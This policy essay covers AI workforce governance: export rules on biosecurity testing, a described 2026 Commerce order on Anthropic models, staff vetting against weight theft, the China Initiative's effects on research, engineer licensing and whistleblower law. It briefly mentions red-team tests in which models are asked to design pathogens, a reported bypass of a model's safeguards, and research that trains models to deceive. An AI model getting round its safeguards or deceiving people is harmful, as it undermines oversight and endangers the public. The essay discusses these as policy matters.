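A database search could not have found any of this unless a court or the police had already recorded it. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents must now assess a person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards. They must also train staff every year to report suspicious behavior. An AI company worried about model theft would need these measures too, and it could not limit them to foreigners, since Ivins was an American who had worked for the Army for two decades.

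### Foreign staff and deemed exports

Nationality matters much more under export law, because an AI company that shows controlled technology to a foreign employee is treated as exporting it (a "deemed export"). The rule does not cover permanent residents or naturalized citizens, so it affects only some foreign-born staff.

Most work on a language model involves no controlled technology. Safety testing is the clearest exception. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how a company tests whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. Testers ask the model to design pathogen sequences, write laboratory protocols and plan ways of acquiring materials, and record its answers. If an answer contains unpublished information about making a controlled toxin, showing it to a Canadian colleague could be an export to Canada.

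Whether the company then needs a license depends on which regulations apply. The Commerce Department doesn't require a license to share many kinds of biological technology with citizens of countries in the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's arms regulations require authorization to share information about a pathogen adapted for military use with almost any foreign person. The company may not know which regulations cover an answer until the model has given it.

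A license can take a month or more, while AI companies try to finish these tests in weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues say that a company must therefore delay the release, use only American testers, or risk breaking the law. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general permission to run such tests without individual licenses. Bloomfield and colleagues add that American testers may also worry about breaking the law, because Section 744.6, the Commerce Department's services rule, forbids work that a person knows "may assist or benefit" the design of a biological weapon. They think testers should be allowed to ask a model to design one for a safety test, but no official guidance confirms that this is allowed.

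The same law also gives companies a reason to test their models, because a company whose public model gives controlled information to a foreign user may be responsible for an illegal export. But the rules discourage some lawful work that would make AI safer.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its newest Claude models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement applied to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

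Anthropic said it could not block foreign persons at short notice without also blocking other users. Online accounts do not normally record their users' citizenship, and an American business customer may have foreign employees who use its account. Anthropic could have identified its own foreign staff far more easily, because American employers must verify that the people they hire may work in the country. Personal clearance is therefore much more practical for the people who build a model than for those who use it.

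The government's reasons remain disputed. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) cites a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

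Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department based the letter partly on a 2018 law that lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had previously supported a license requirement for every foreigner in the world. The department had also advised companies since 2009 that letting someone use software remotely, without transferring the software itself, was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

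On June 26 a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Because it never published a general rule, other companies don't know what would lead to a similar letter.

The order restricted access to a product, but it affected Anthropic's foreign researchers much as a services rule would, because they could not study or improve a model they were forbidden to use. Lena Ortiz, the American engineer who specializes in efficient training, could have carried on with the same work. The order treated a Chinese intern the same as a British scientist who had spent years making the models safer.

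### Vetting people by their access

In July 2026, Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposed a middle course between ignoring the risk and excluding foreigners. AI companies would adopt technology control plans, which defense contractors and universities have used for decades to record who may see controlled information and on what terms. The companies would also log employees' queries to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that was not in any file.

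The amount of vetting would depend on what an employee could do. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted parties. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would face a review of their foreign ties. The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would go through something close to a government security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, financial checks and continuous monitoring.

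The argument for strict screening at the top is that one theft could be irreversible. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of economic espionage, uploaded thousands of pages before anyone stopped him, and a copied model could do more damage than his files. Companies also have trouble investigating foreign influence themselves. In California, an employer that commissions an investigative report on an applicant must disclose the inquiry and offer the applicant a copy, which could alert a spy. Just Security suggests the government could hold the sensitive information and give companies only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 already lists help with vetting among the services agencies may offer AI companies.

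That arrangement would make mistakes hard to correct. An AI researcher turned down on a secret recommendation might never learn that an investigator had confused her with someone else. When the FBI refuses a biologist, she can at least find out which statutory ground applies and appeal, even if appeals rarely succeed.

Reviewing foreign ties could also make nationality a factor again. The Just Security proposal would base decisions on a person's contacts and conduct. It is modeled on an arms regulation whose screening covers regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their citizens. An engineer whose parents live in Chengdu will meet both criteria. Reviewers would have to distinguish family visits from signs of recruitment, and many academics of Chinese origin already fear suspicion.

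### How heavy the burden would be

Just Security cites CSET's finding that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 70 percent of them are in that group, and all 700 need an export license. If each waits a month, the company loses 700 person-months of controlled work, or about 58 person-years. This is an upper limit for a one-month wait, because many of the 700 will be citizens or permanent residents. If the company confined controlled work to a small group and only 35 people needed licenses, it would lose about three person-years, and those employees could do other work while they waited.

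The delay could be much longer for Chinese citizens. No general exception in the Commerce rules covers them, and the State Department's policy is to deny them access to arms data. MacroPolo, a research group, found that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China. If these rules made American laboratories unattractive, some of those researchers would probably work in China instead, where the United States would have even less influence over what they built.

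A biology-style records check on everyone would be easier to run. Checking 2,000 frontier researchers every three years would mean about 670 checks a year, equal to around 16 percent of the approvals the select agent program now grants. If current staff could keep working during their first check, mainly new hires would face delays. Full security clearances would cost far more per person, which is a good reason to reserve them for the few people who can copy the weights.

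### Approving the experiment as well as the person

Vetting restricts who does the work but not what they do, so a company whose entire staff had passed the strictest check could still train a model that nobody knew how to control.

The select agent program also requires advance approval for three kinds of experiment, even if everyone involved has passed the FBI check. One is making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors or farmers rely on to control it. The program received two requests for such experiments in 2024, both to make modified botulinum toxin, and approved both. An AI version could require approval for training runs above a certain size, or for attempts to make a model improve its own successors, no matter who carried them out.

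Officials would have to revise such a list much more often than they revise the biological one. *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper on the select agent program, found that the government had changed the list of highest-risk agents only twice since creating it, each time by adding an agent, and had published no criteria for removing one. Anthrax is as dangerous as it was in 2003, but a training run that seems alarming this year may be routine in two years. If it stayed on the list, researchers would have to wait for permission to do what anyone could do with a downloaded model.

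## The China Initiative and its effect on academic research

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a program to prosecute spying and trade-secret theft that benefited the Chinese government. By the time it ended in February 2022, prosecutors had charged professors at universities including Harvard and MIT, mostly with hiding Chinese jobs or money. Several teams used surveys and millions of publication records to measure how other researchers reacted to the initiative, which nobody seems to have done after J. Reece Roth's conviction. Their work is the best available evidence of how much lawful research people give up when a government prosecutes individual scientists.

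### Spies and grant applications

The Department of Justice (2021) justified the program with figures from its own cases. About 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and around 60 percent of trade-secret theft cases had some connection to China. Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, said that Chinese recruitment programs paid scientists at American universities to secretly take federally funded research to China.

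A professor could often legally work for a Chinese university or accept its money, but had to disclose these ties when applying for federal grants. Prosecutors could therefore charge a professor with leaving them off an application, without showing that any secret had reached China.

Prosecutors had a reason to look for grant-fraud cases. According to the South China Morning Post, the Justice Department expected each of the 93 US attorneys' offices to bring at least one case under the initiative. An office that found no espionage in its district could meet that target with a grant-fraud charge. Michael German, a former FBI agent quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021), said that investigators were under pressure to produce indictments and that many of the cases were weak.

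### How the cases ended

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon et al., 2024) cites a count of 77 China Initiative cases of all kinds. *Academic Economic Espionage?* (Rowe, 2023) examines the court files of eleven professors. Prosecutors charged none of them with economic espionage, and the usual charges were wire fraud, tax offenses and failing to disclose foreign funding. Eight professors were guilty of at least one charge, a judge acquitted one, and prosecutors dropped the charges against the other two.

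One of those two, the Temple University physicist Xiaoxing Xi, doesn't belong in a count of the program's results, because the FBI arrested him in 2015, before the program began. Prosecutors accused him of sending colleagues in China the design of a proprietary laboratory heater, then learned that the drawings showed a different, publicly available device. An appeals court has since overturned one of the eight convictions. That leaves seven convictions among ten professors on Rowe's count. The rate is high, but Rowe suggests that the lesser charges were easier to prove than espionage.

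Some professors had concealed substantial payments. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a former head of Harvard's chemistry department, of offenses that included failing to report income from a university in Wuhan. Other cases fell apart:

- **Gang Chen**, an engineer at MIT, faced grant-fraud charges for 371 days, which he called a "living hell", according to NextShark's *Trump’s China Initiative could soon make a comeback*. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022 and admitted that they could no longer meet their burden of proof, as Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance* recounts.
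- **Anming Hu**, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, where Roth had taught, allegedly hid a joint appointment in China while receiving NASA money. In September 2021 a judge acquitted him because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to deceive NASA.
- **Feng Tao**, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, was among the first researchers arrested under the program. A jury convicted him on four counts, and the judge reversed three of them in September 2022, according to Robitzski, in *Department of Justice Ends Controversial China Initiative*. The judge gave him no prison time for the fourth and remarked that "this is not an espionage case". The appeals court overturned that conviction in July 2024, almost five years after prosecutors had charged him.

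The prosecutions harmed professors even when they won in court. Rowe found that the professors lost or nearly lost their jobs when they were arrested, and that legal bills threatened them with financial ruin.

### Why the government stopped, and whether it has started again

Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, announced the end of the China Initiative in a speech on February 23, 2022, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022). He defended the program's purpose, saying that genuine national security concerns had driven the department's actions, and described Chinese agents stealing everything from semiconductor technology to seeds that had taken years to develop. A few weeks earlier, FBI Director Christopher Wray had said that more than 2,000 FBI investigations concerned Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology, according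 to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025).

Olsen objected to grouping the cases by country, which he said had created a harmful perception that the department used a lower standard for conduct linked to China or viewed people with Chinese family ties differently. He also acknowledged complaints that the grant cases were creating a "chilling atmosphere" for scientists. From then on, his division would supervise academic cases and weigh the evidence of intent, how much the omission mattered, and whether the case was connected to national or economic security. If a researcher voluntarily corrected an old form and settled the matter with the funding agency, that would count against prosecution.

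Congress has considered reviving the China Initiative. In September 2025, the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package whose accompanying report included an instruction for the Justice Department to restore the program's policies (Samson, 2026, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*). Legislators removed the instruction before the final vote in January 2026 (Asian American Scholar Forum, 2026, *Community Victory*).

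The program hasn't formally returned, but some lawyers think the government has revived it in practice. In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, said that scrutiny of researchers with links to China had risen sharply and that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". Samson (2026) adds in *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* that most of the investigations Fisher described had not yet led to charges. Such investigations can still frighten people, but they leave few public records, which makes Fisher's claim hard to check.

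### What scientists told surveyors

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known survey, which covered scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions reports that 61 percent of respondents had considered leaving the country and 45 percent were avoiding federal grant applications.

These percentages probably overstate the fear among Chinese-American scientists as a whole. The 1,304 respondents were volunteers, not a random sample. The response rate is unknown, and people who felt threatened had more reason to answer. The 2022 preprint, *Caught in the Crossfire*, reports that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers, but that figure combines 51 percent who felt unsafe with 21 percent who weren't sure.

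A second survey, by researchers at the University of Arizona and a Chinese-American organization, compared academic scientists of Chinese descent with other academic scientists, questioning nearly 2,000 in total. According to Times Higher Education's *Ethnic Chinese scientists fear heavy US surveillance*, the ethnic Chinese scientists were significantly more likely to avoid seeking federal money because they feared scrutiny. This difference makes it harder to attribute Xie and colleagues' result to a general reluctance to apply for grants. Neither survey shows how many good projects were never started.

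### What happened to research

In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) used scientists' publications to study a separate campaign by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. In August 2018 the NIH director wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the known investigations involved 214 scientists, and 90 percent of them concerned money or activities in China. Some scientists lost grants or jobs, but criminal investigations were rare.

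Jia and colleagues compared 35,140 senior life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked only with partners in other foreign countries. They measured how the gap between the groups changed after 2018, which removes any influence that affected both groups equally. The two groups had followed similar trends before the investigations. The scientists with Chinese partners then published 2.1 percent fewer biomedical papers than expected from the comparison group's trend, and citations to their biomedical work fell by about 10 percent.

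Most of this change must have come from people whom nobody had accused. Even if all 214 investigated scientists had been in the first group, they would have made up less than 1 percent of it. Jia and colleagues also found no larger effect at universities with publicly known investigations.

The 10 percent fall in citations is harder to interpret, since Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the papers were worse or other scientists were less willing to cite them. Flynn and colleagues found that researchers in China began citing American work less after 2016. Scientists with Chinese partners probably had more readers in China, so part of the fall may reflect fewer citations from researchers there.

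Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, used a similar method across science and engineering. They matched 6,926 researchers who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar researchers who had worked with other foreigners. After 2018, the first group received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year relative to the second. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the second. The losses were heaviest in areas including engineering and computing. The lower funding could mean that agencies rejected more applications or that researchers submitted fewer.

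Many of the researchers changed topics. Chen, for example, switched from semiconductors to fluid dynamics after his case. Changing topics reduced the loss of funding in less sensitive fields, but in fields such as nanotechnology and electronics, researchers who switched lost even more. These researchers may have been under the greatest pressure to switch, so switching didn't necessarily cause the extra loss.

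### The program, the pandemic and politics

The pandemic began a little over a year after the program and also disrupted work with China, but it is unlikely to explain the whole decline. In Jia and colleagues' data, scientists with Chinese partners had always been more productive, and their lead started to shrink in 2019, before the pandemic. Leaving out papers about COVID-19 did not change the result. The decline was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money, which suggests that the investigations contributed. It was also larger in fields with more US–China collaboration, but China's long border closure could also explain that. The pandemic may still have increased the later losses.

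The China Initiative's effect on research is hard to separate from the effect of general hostility between the United States and China. Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter American doctoral programs, and that ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8 to 11 percent less productive. Many of these changes began around 2016, two years before the Initiative. They also affected people whom prosecutors were unlikely to target, such as ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries. Enrollment fell more in Republican-leaning states, although federal law was the same everywhere. Flynn and colleagues concluded that perceived hostility mattered more than formal policy.

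That conclusion fits students' choices better than it fits the results for established scientists. Jia and colleagues adjusted for trends that affected all Asian researchers and found an additional decline among researchers with Chinese collaborators, starting just after the NIH letter. Enforcement probably caused some of that decline, but the Justice Department program, the NIH campaign and the US–China trade war all began in 2018, and no published estimate seems to isolate the effect of the prosecutions.

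Counts of scientists leaving the country also can't isolate the program's effect. According to NextShark, departures of Chinese-born scientists rose from 900 in 2010 to more than 2,600 in 2021. The Stanford center reports a 75 percent increase after the program began. If that increase ran from 2018 to 2021, departures grew by 6 or 7 percent a year before the program and by about 20 percent a year during it. But China was also spending heavily to recruit scientists, and some people may have gone home because of the pandemic.

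The data closest to AI are weak evidence that geopolitical tensions harmed researchers. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) covers 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States, about half of whom entered American academia after 2018. The paper treats this as a sign that tensions had damaged the profession, especially its older members. But it also reports that the group had grown by about 10 percent a year. At that rate, a group doubles in just over seven years, so about half the professors would be recent arrivals even if nobody had been driven out.

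### Why people avoided more than the law forbade

Twelve scientists told Jia and colleagues why some of them chose between Chinese partners and American funding, although the law allowed both. Some worried that any reporting mistake would bring intense scrutiny. The scientists also had to keep consulting administrators about constantly changing rules.

Unclear disclosure duties make it sensible for researchers to retreat from ties with China. Suppose a grant form asks about foreign appointments, and a biologist holds an unpaid honorary title in Shanghai that she hasn't used for years. She may not know whether to list it, and she wouldn't risk making a mistake if she had no Chinese ties at all.

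The work a researcher loses to an investigation matters as much as the sentence. Suppose the biologist thinks an investigation would set her back five years, even if it cleared her. If her risk of being investigated is 214 in 35,140, her expected loss is only about 11 days, and she should keep any collaboration worth more than that. If she thinks the risk is one in twenty, her expected loss is three months, and she might reasonably drop a useful project.

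A researcher has no good way to find out which estimate of her risk is right. The 214 known cases are a minimum, and the risk was probably higher for scientists of Chinese descent. The government doesn't publish how many people left similar ties off their forms without consequences, or why it prosecuted the ones it did. When enforcement looks arbitrary, a careful researcher can't reassure herself by comparing her conduct with the defendants'. She may instead judge her risk by whether she shares their ancestry or links to China, as many innocent people do.

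Lighter maximum sentences would not have helped Chen much, since he lost a year without a trial. Olsen's policy of letting people correct old forms addressed the problem more directly by making honest mistakes less dangerous. It also made it less risky to ask for advice, as Roth had done, which helped prosecutors convict him. But the policy relied on prosecutors' discretion, and a later administration could change it. No study seems to have tested whether it led researchers to resume the work they had dropped.

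### When avoidance would make AI safer

Suppose Congress banned AI training runs above a certain size and made engineers personally liable for exceeding the limit. Lena Ortiz, the specialist in efficient training, might stay far below it because she wasn't sure how inspectors would count computing power. She would be giving up lawful work, and some useful models would never be built, but much of the work she gave up would resemble what Congress wanted to stop. Her caution would also provide a margin of safety as better methods made smaller runs more capable.

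The same caution would do harm if the law banned "developing dangerous capabilities". Safety researchers sometimes have to produce the behavior they want to prevent. For instance, they may train a model to deceive in order to learn whether further training can remove the deception. A university researcher with a single grant could easily decide this wasn't worth the risk, while a large AI company could pay for legal advice, defend its staff and continue. A vague law might therefore reduce independent safety research more than frontier development.

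Exchanges with Chinese safety researchers would be especially vulnerable. The scientists whom Jia and colleagues interviewed became reluctant to start projects with Chinese institutions, and output fell even in fields with no obvious connection to national security. If AI researchers reacted the same way, they would drop a joint project on detecting dangerous behavior as readily as one on building a more capable model. Some might leave the United States. The Stanford center reports that two-thirds of the scientists who relocated after 2018 went to China, where an AI researcher could continue work that an American law had banned.

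Congress could reduce the damage by listing permitted safety work and letting researchers rely on that list in court. But companies would then have a reason to describe ordinary development as safety research, particularly because testing a model's dangerous abilities can also show how to strengthen them. To tell the two apart, officials would have to examine what a team was doing with its results, which takes more expertise than checking whether a grant form omitted an appointment at a Chinese institution.

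## Licenses and codes of conduct for engineers

Governments leave many judgments about safety to licensed professionals, such as doctors and civil engineers, who can lose the right to practice if they judge badly. Several researchers have proposed something similar for AI. American engineering regulators have already tried to license software engineers, and almost nobody took the exam.

### How a license binds its holder

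A professional license usually requires a degree, supervised experience and an exam. License holders must follow a code of conduct, and only they may legally perform certain tasks, such as prescribing drugs or approving the design of a bridge. A regulator hears complaints, and other experts in the field judge whether the professional's decisions were sound. The heaviest penalty is removal from the register, which ends the person's right to perform those tasks.

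NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023), in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, counted 229 regulated professions in Ireland. Members of 69 of these must carry insurance to compensate people they harm, and all 69 involve work that can damage someone's health, safety or rights. In the European Union, some regulators must also warn their counterparts in other member states when they restrict someone's practice, so a doctor who loses her license in one country can't quietly start again in another.

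Some laws protect only a job title, such as "software engineer", so an unlicensed person can do the same work and call herself a developer. Every Canadian province and territory reserves that title, but they differ in how they regulate the work itself. Engineers Canada, which represents the regulators, has found software engineering difficult to regulate because it overlaps with ordinary software development.

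Licensing has a large advantage over the export rules that sent J. Reece Roth to prison, because a licensing board can act against bad work without proving that anyone willfully broke the law. But its main penalty, revoking the license, matters only to someone who still needs one. Suppose Lena Ortiz, the specialist in efficient training, needed a license to run large training jobs in California. The board could revoke it if she helped a military laboratory in Beijing, but she would lose little if she planned to stay there.

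### The exam that 81 people took

Almost one in four American jobs requires a license (Hadley, 2022, *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*). In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional societies in computing, opposed licensing, calling it "premature" and doubting that it would make software better or more reliable.

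The national council that writes engineering exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013. Only 81 people took it over five sittings, and the council dropped it in April 2019.

Hadley blames a lack of interest outside Texas, weak enforcement, and generous exemptions even within Texas. American engineering laws commonly exempt people who design products for their own employer. A similar rule for AI would exempt nearly everyone at a frontier company, since they work on their employer's models.

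Hadley concludes that the prospects for licensing AI developers are poor. But the low turnout for the exam is weak evidence that licensing itself would fail, because most programmers could get the same jobs without it. Medical students take their exams because they can't practice without passing. Political opposition is better evidence against licensing. Software was already a large industry in 1998, its main professional society opposed licensing, and few legislators wanted to make it compulsory.

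The ACM's objection may also apply more strongly to AI. An exam works best when experts agree on what a competent person should know. Civil engineers can test whether candidates can calculate how much weight a beam will carry. Nobody has an equally reliable way to predict whether a new model will deceive its users, so an AI exam could test knowledge of current methods but couldn't show that a candidate knew how to make a model safe.

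### What computing codes ask for

Computing codes of ethics resemble the civil engineers' code more than their reputation suggests. American civil engineers have a duty to put public health, safety and welfare first. The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, which the ACM wrote with the computing branch of the engineering society IEEE, says software engineers should also act in the public interest. According to its preamble, a code's aspirations can become "high sounding but empty" without details.

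*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) similarly criticizes the computing codes as short and theoretical, with few specific rules of behavior. Medicine's codes are far more detailed because doctors have revised them over generations, often after scandals.

The larger difference is in enforcement. A civil engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can lose her license and with it much of her career. The ACM and IEEE can only expel a member, who can go on writing software as before. The engineer responsible for a bridge is also easier to identify, because she signs the drawings. Mittelstadt points out that large teams build AI systems, that there may be no single person who fully understands the result, and that investigators can rarely trace a problem to one decision.

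### Whether reading a code changes decisions

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the ACM code on 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. All imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version of it, with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

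Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, on subjects such as collecting users' data, being honest with customers and reporting problems. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Going by the published counts, 42 of the 105 professionals were willing to write such software, including 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of conduct.

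None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the software, while 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that real cases might influence developers more than a code does. That may be right, but students who followed the news about Volkswagen may already have cared more about ethics. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the experiment can't show whether the pattern holds for experienced developers.

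The main result is also less conclusive than it sounds, because the groups were small. On one question about intellectual property, 71 percent of the professionals with the code chose the first option, compared with 50 percent of those without it. Even that gap was not statistically significant after McNamara and colleagues corrected for testing 11 dilemmas. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, which may have had some of the same effect as the code.

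More importantly, the experiment tested only the effect of reading a code. Nobody in it could lose a job or a license, as a licensed engineer can for violating one. Mittelstadt cites a review of many studies which found that a code's mere existence had no discernible effect on unethical behavior. Codes made a difference only when organizations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

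Later research on software has had similar results. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several other studies to support the view that guidelines alone don't change professionals' decisions. In one study it describes, developers sometimes voiced ethical concerns but had no clear way to address them in their products. Nobody seems to have repeated McNamara and colleagues' experiment with an added penalty for breaking the code.

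### The AI architect

In *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?*, Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020) of University College Dublin proposed a new regulated profession, the "AI architect", who would certify an AI product much as a chartered civil engineer certifies a structure. The core of the proposal is a code with penalties. NiFhaolain and colleagues developed the idea further three years later.

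Under this plan, the law would require an architect to sign off on certain AI systems. Most programmers would not need a license, because only the people who signed would belong to the profession. The architect would check the training data, monitor the system during development and use, and approve any substantial change. She would also have to explain the system's decisions honestly. For example, a bank that refused someone a loan could not invent a more convenient reason than the one its software had used.

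The architect's duties to the public would come before her duties to her employer. Company lawyers in England already work under a similar rule. If she approved a system carelessly, her regulator could discipline her and people harmed by the system could sue her, with her insurance covering the damages. If her professional duty required her to refuse approval, her employer could not lawfully fire her for refusing. An ordinary "ethics lead" has no such protection, and a company can change its ethics guidelines or abolish her job at any time.

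NiFhaolain and colleagues expect technology companies to dislike the cost. They propose starting with systems that governments buy, so that companies would have a commercial reason to hire architects before the law required it. They also suggest that architects could serve as the human overseers that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Regulators could then test the idea by comparing systems that caused harm with similar ones an architect had supervised.

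The plan suits a loan-approval system better than a frontier model. A bank's architect can check whether the software rejects some groups unfairly, and if she makes a mistake, the bank can correct it. The architect of a frontier model would have to approve the training run before anyone knew what the model could do. If she waited until the model was ready for sale, employees would already have been using it and a thief could already have copied it.

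An AI architect would also need a standard like the building code a civil engineer can point to when she refuses to sign. Without one, the architect might have only her own judgment. Insurance would be difficult too, since no insurer could pay for the worst accidents people fear from advanced AI.

California has started by regulating outside auditors rather than employees. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed bills on independent audits. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems in the state will have to join a public register and meet standards of independence and reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). This is probably the closest thing so far to a registered AI profession. But neither the register nor a separate system of state-approved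 auditors requires AI companies to be audited, so a company can still release a model without any registered person signing off on it.

### Employers' power and the value of a signature

Mittelstadt's main objection to relying on individual ethics is that "developers will always be constrained by the institutions that employ them". Managers press developers to cut costs and work faster. A doctor has a patient whose interests come first, but a developer at a private company has no equivalent. The company's legal duties are mainly to its shareholders. Mittelstadt worries that talk of professional ethics draws attention to unethical individuals and away from unethical businesses.

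In the same paper, however, he recommends licensing developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with those who build facial recognition for the police, alongside rules for the companies themselves.

Ní Fhaoláin and Hines reply that a required signature would shift power from employers to engineers. An engineer who objects to a project today can do little besides complain or leave. If the company needed her certificate, and she could be barred from her profession for giving it improperly, she could refuse and explain that she had no choice. Her manager would also find it harder to treat the refusal as disloyalty.

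This is a good reply if the company has only one architect, but a large company might have many and need only one of them to sign. Suppose it employs 20, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing to approve a dangerous training run. The chance that all 20 refuse is about 1 percent, so the company will almost certainly get a signature, perhaps from its least careful architect.

The law could make this harder by requiring companies to report every refusal to the regulator, and requiring the next architect to explain in writing why she disagreed. She would know that if something went wrong, investigators would start with her explanation. A company could still hire people likely to agree with it, but it would have more trouble hiding that an expert had refused.

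### Protection for people who refuse or report

According to McNamara and colleagues, software engineers at Volkswagen objected to the cheating device but raised their concerns only with management. An engineer in that position needs someone other than management to report to, and some protection if she does.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI employees from retaliation if they report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that employers must tell staff about their rights every year and provide an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. They must also give monthly updates to anyone who files a report and quarterly summaries to the company's directors and officers. According to CalMatters, an employee who sues successfully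 can recover legal fees.

The whistleblower protection in California's AI law is narrow. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The final law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who worked on training efficiency and happened to see a dangerous test result might not qualify.

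The risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). An employee who thinks a model could help someone kill 20 people may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people and smaller dangers. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had broken no law. An employee could go to Congress, the Justice Department or her manager. If the company punished her, she could get her job back and twice her lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill would stop companies from using employment contracts to force these disputes into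 private arbitration.

Senator Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on May 15, 2025, with five other senators, including Josh Hawley, who had proposed a bill to ban Americans from AI research with China. The Senate sent Grassley's bill to a committee the same day, and Legisletter listed no further action as of June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The original bill, like Hawley's, will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first.

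Congress could also weaken the California law. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill released in June 2026, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, though it has its own whistleblower protections, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The final wording would determine whether the freeze suspends SB 53's protections for employees.

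Even a strong law may not outweigh employees' financial reasons to keep quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its contracts. Sayidali and colleagues also describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it had fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor other employees can tell who is right, and that uncertainty may lead employees to keep quiet.

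SB 53 and Grassley's bill concern people who report a danger. Someone who refuses to work on a dangerous but lawful project has much less protection. California employers may not punish a worker for refusing to break the law, but they can generally fire one who refuses a lawful assignment. The Irish proposal would give architects this protection, because refusing to sign would be part of their job.

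### The doctors and the executions

A profession can also refuse as a group to take part in something. On January 18, 2007, the North Carolina Medical Board announced that doctors who helped carry out an execution could face discipline. State law required a doctor to be present, so the board said it would not punish doctors merely for attending. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *North Carolina Department of Correction v. North Carolina Medical Board*, the forbidden acts included monitoring the prisoner's vital signs, choosing where to insert the needle, giving technical advice, and inspecting the injection equipment.

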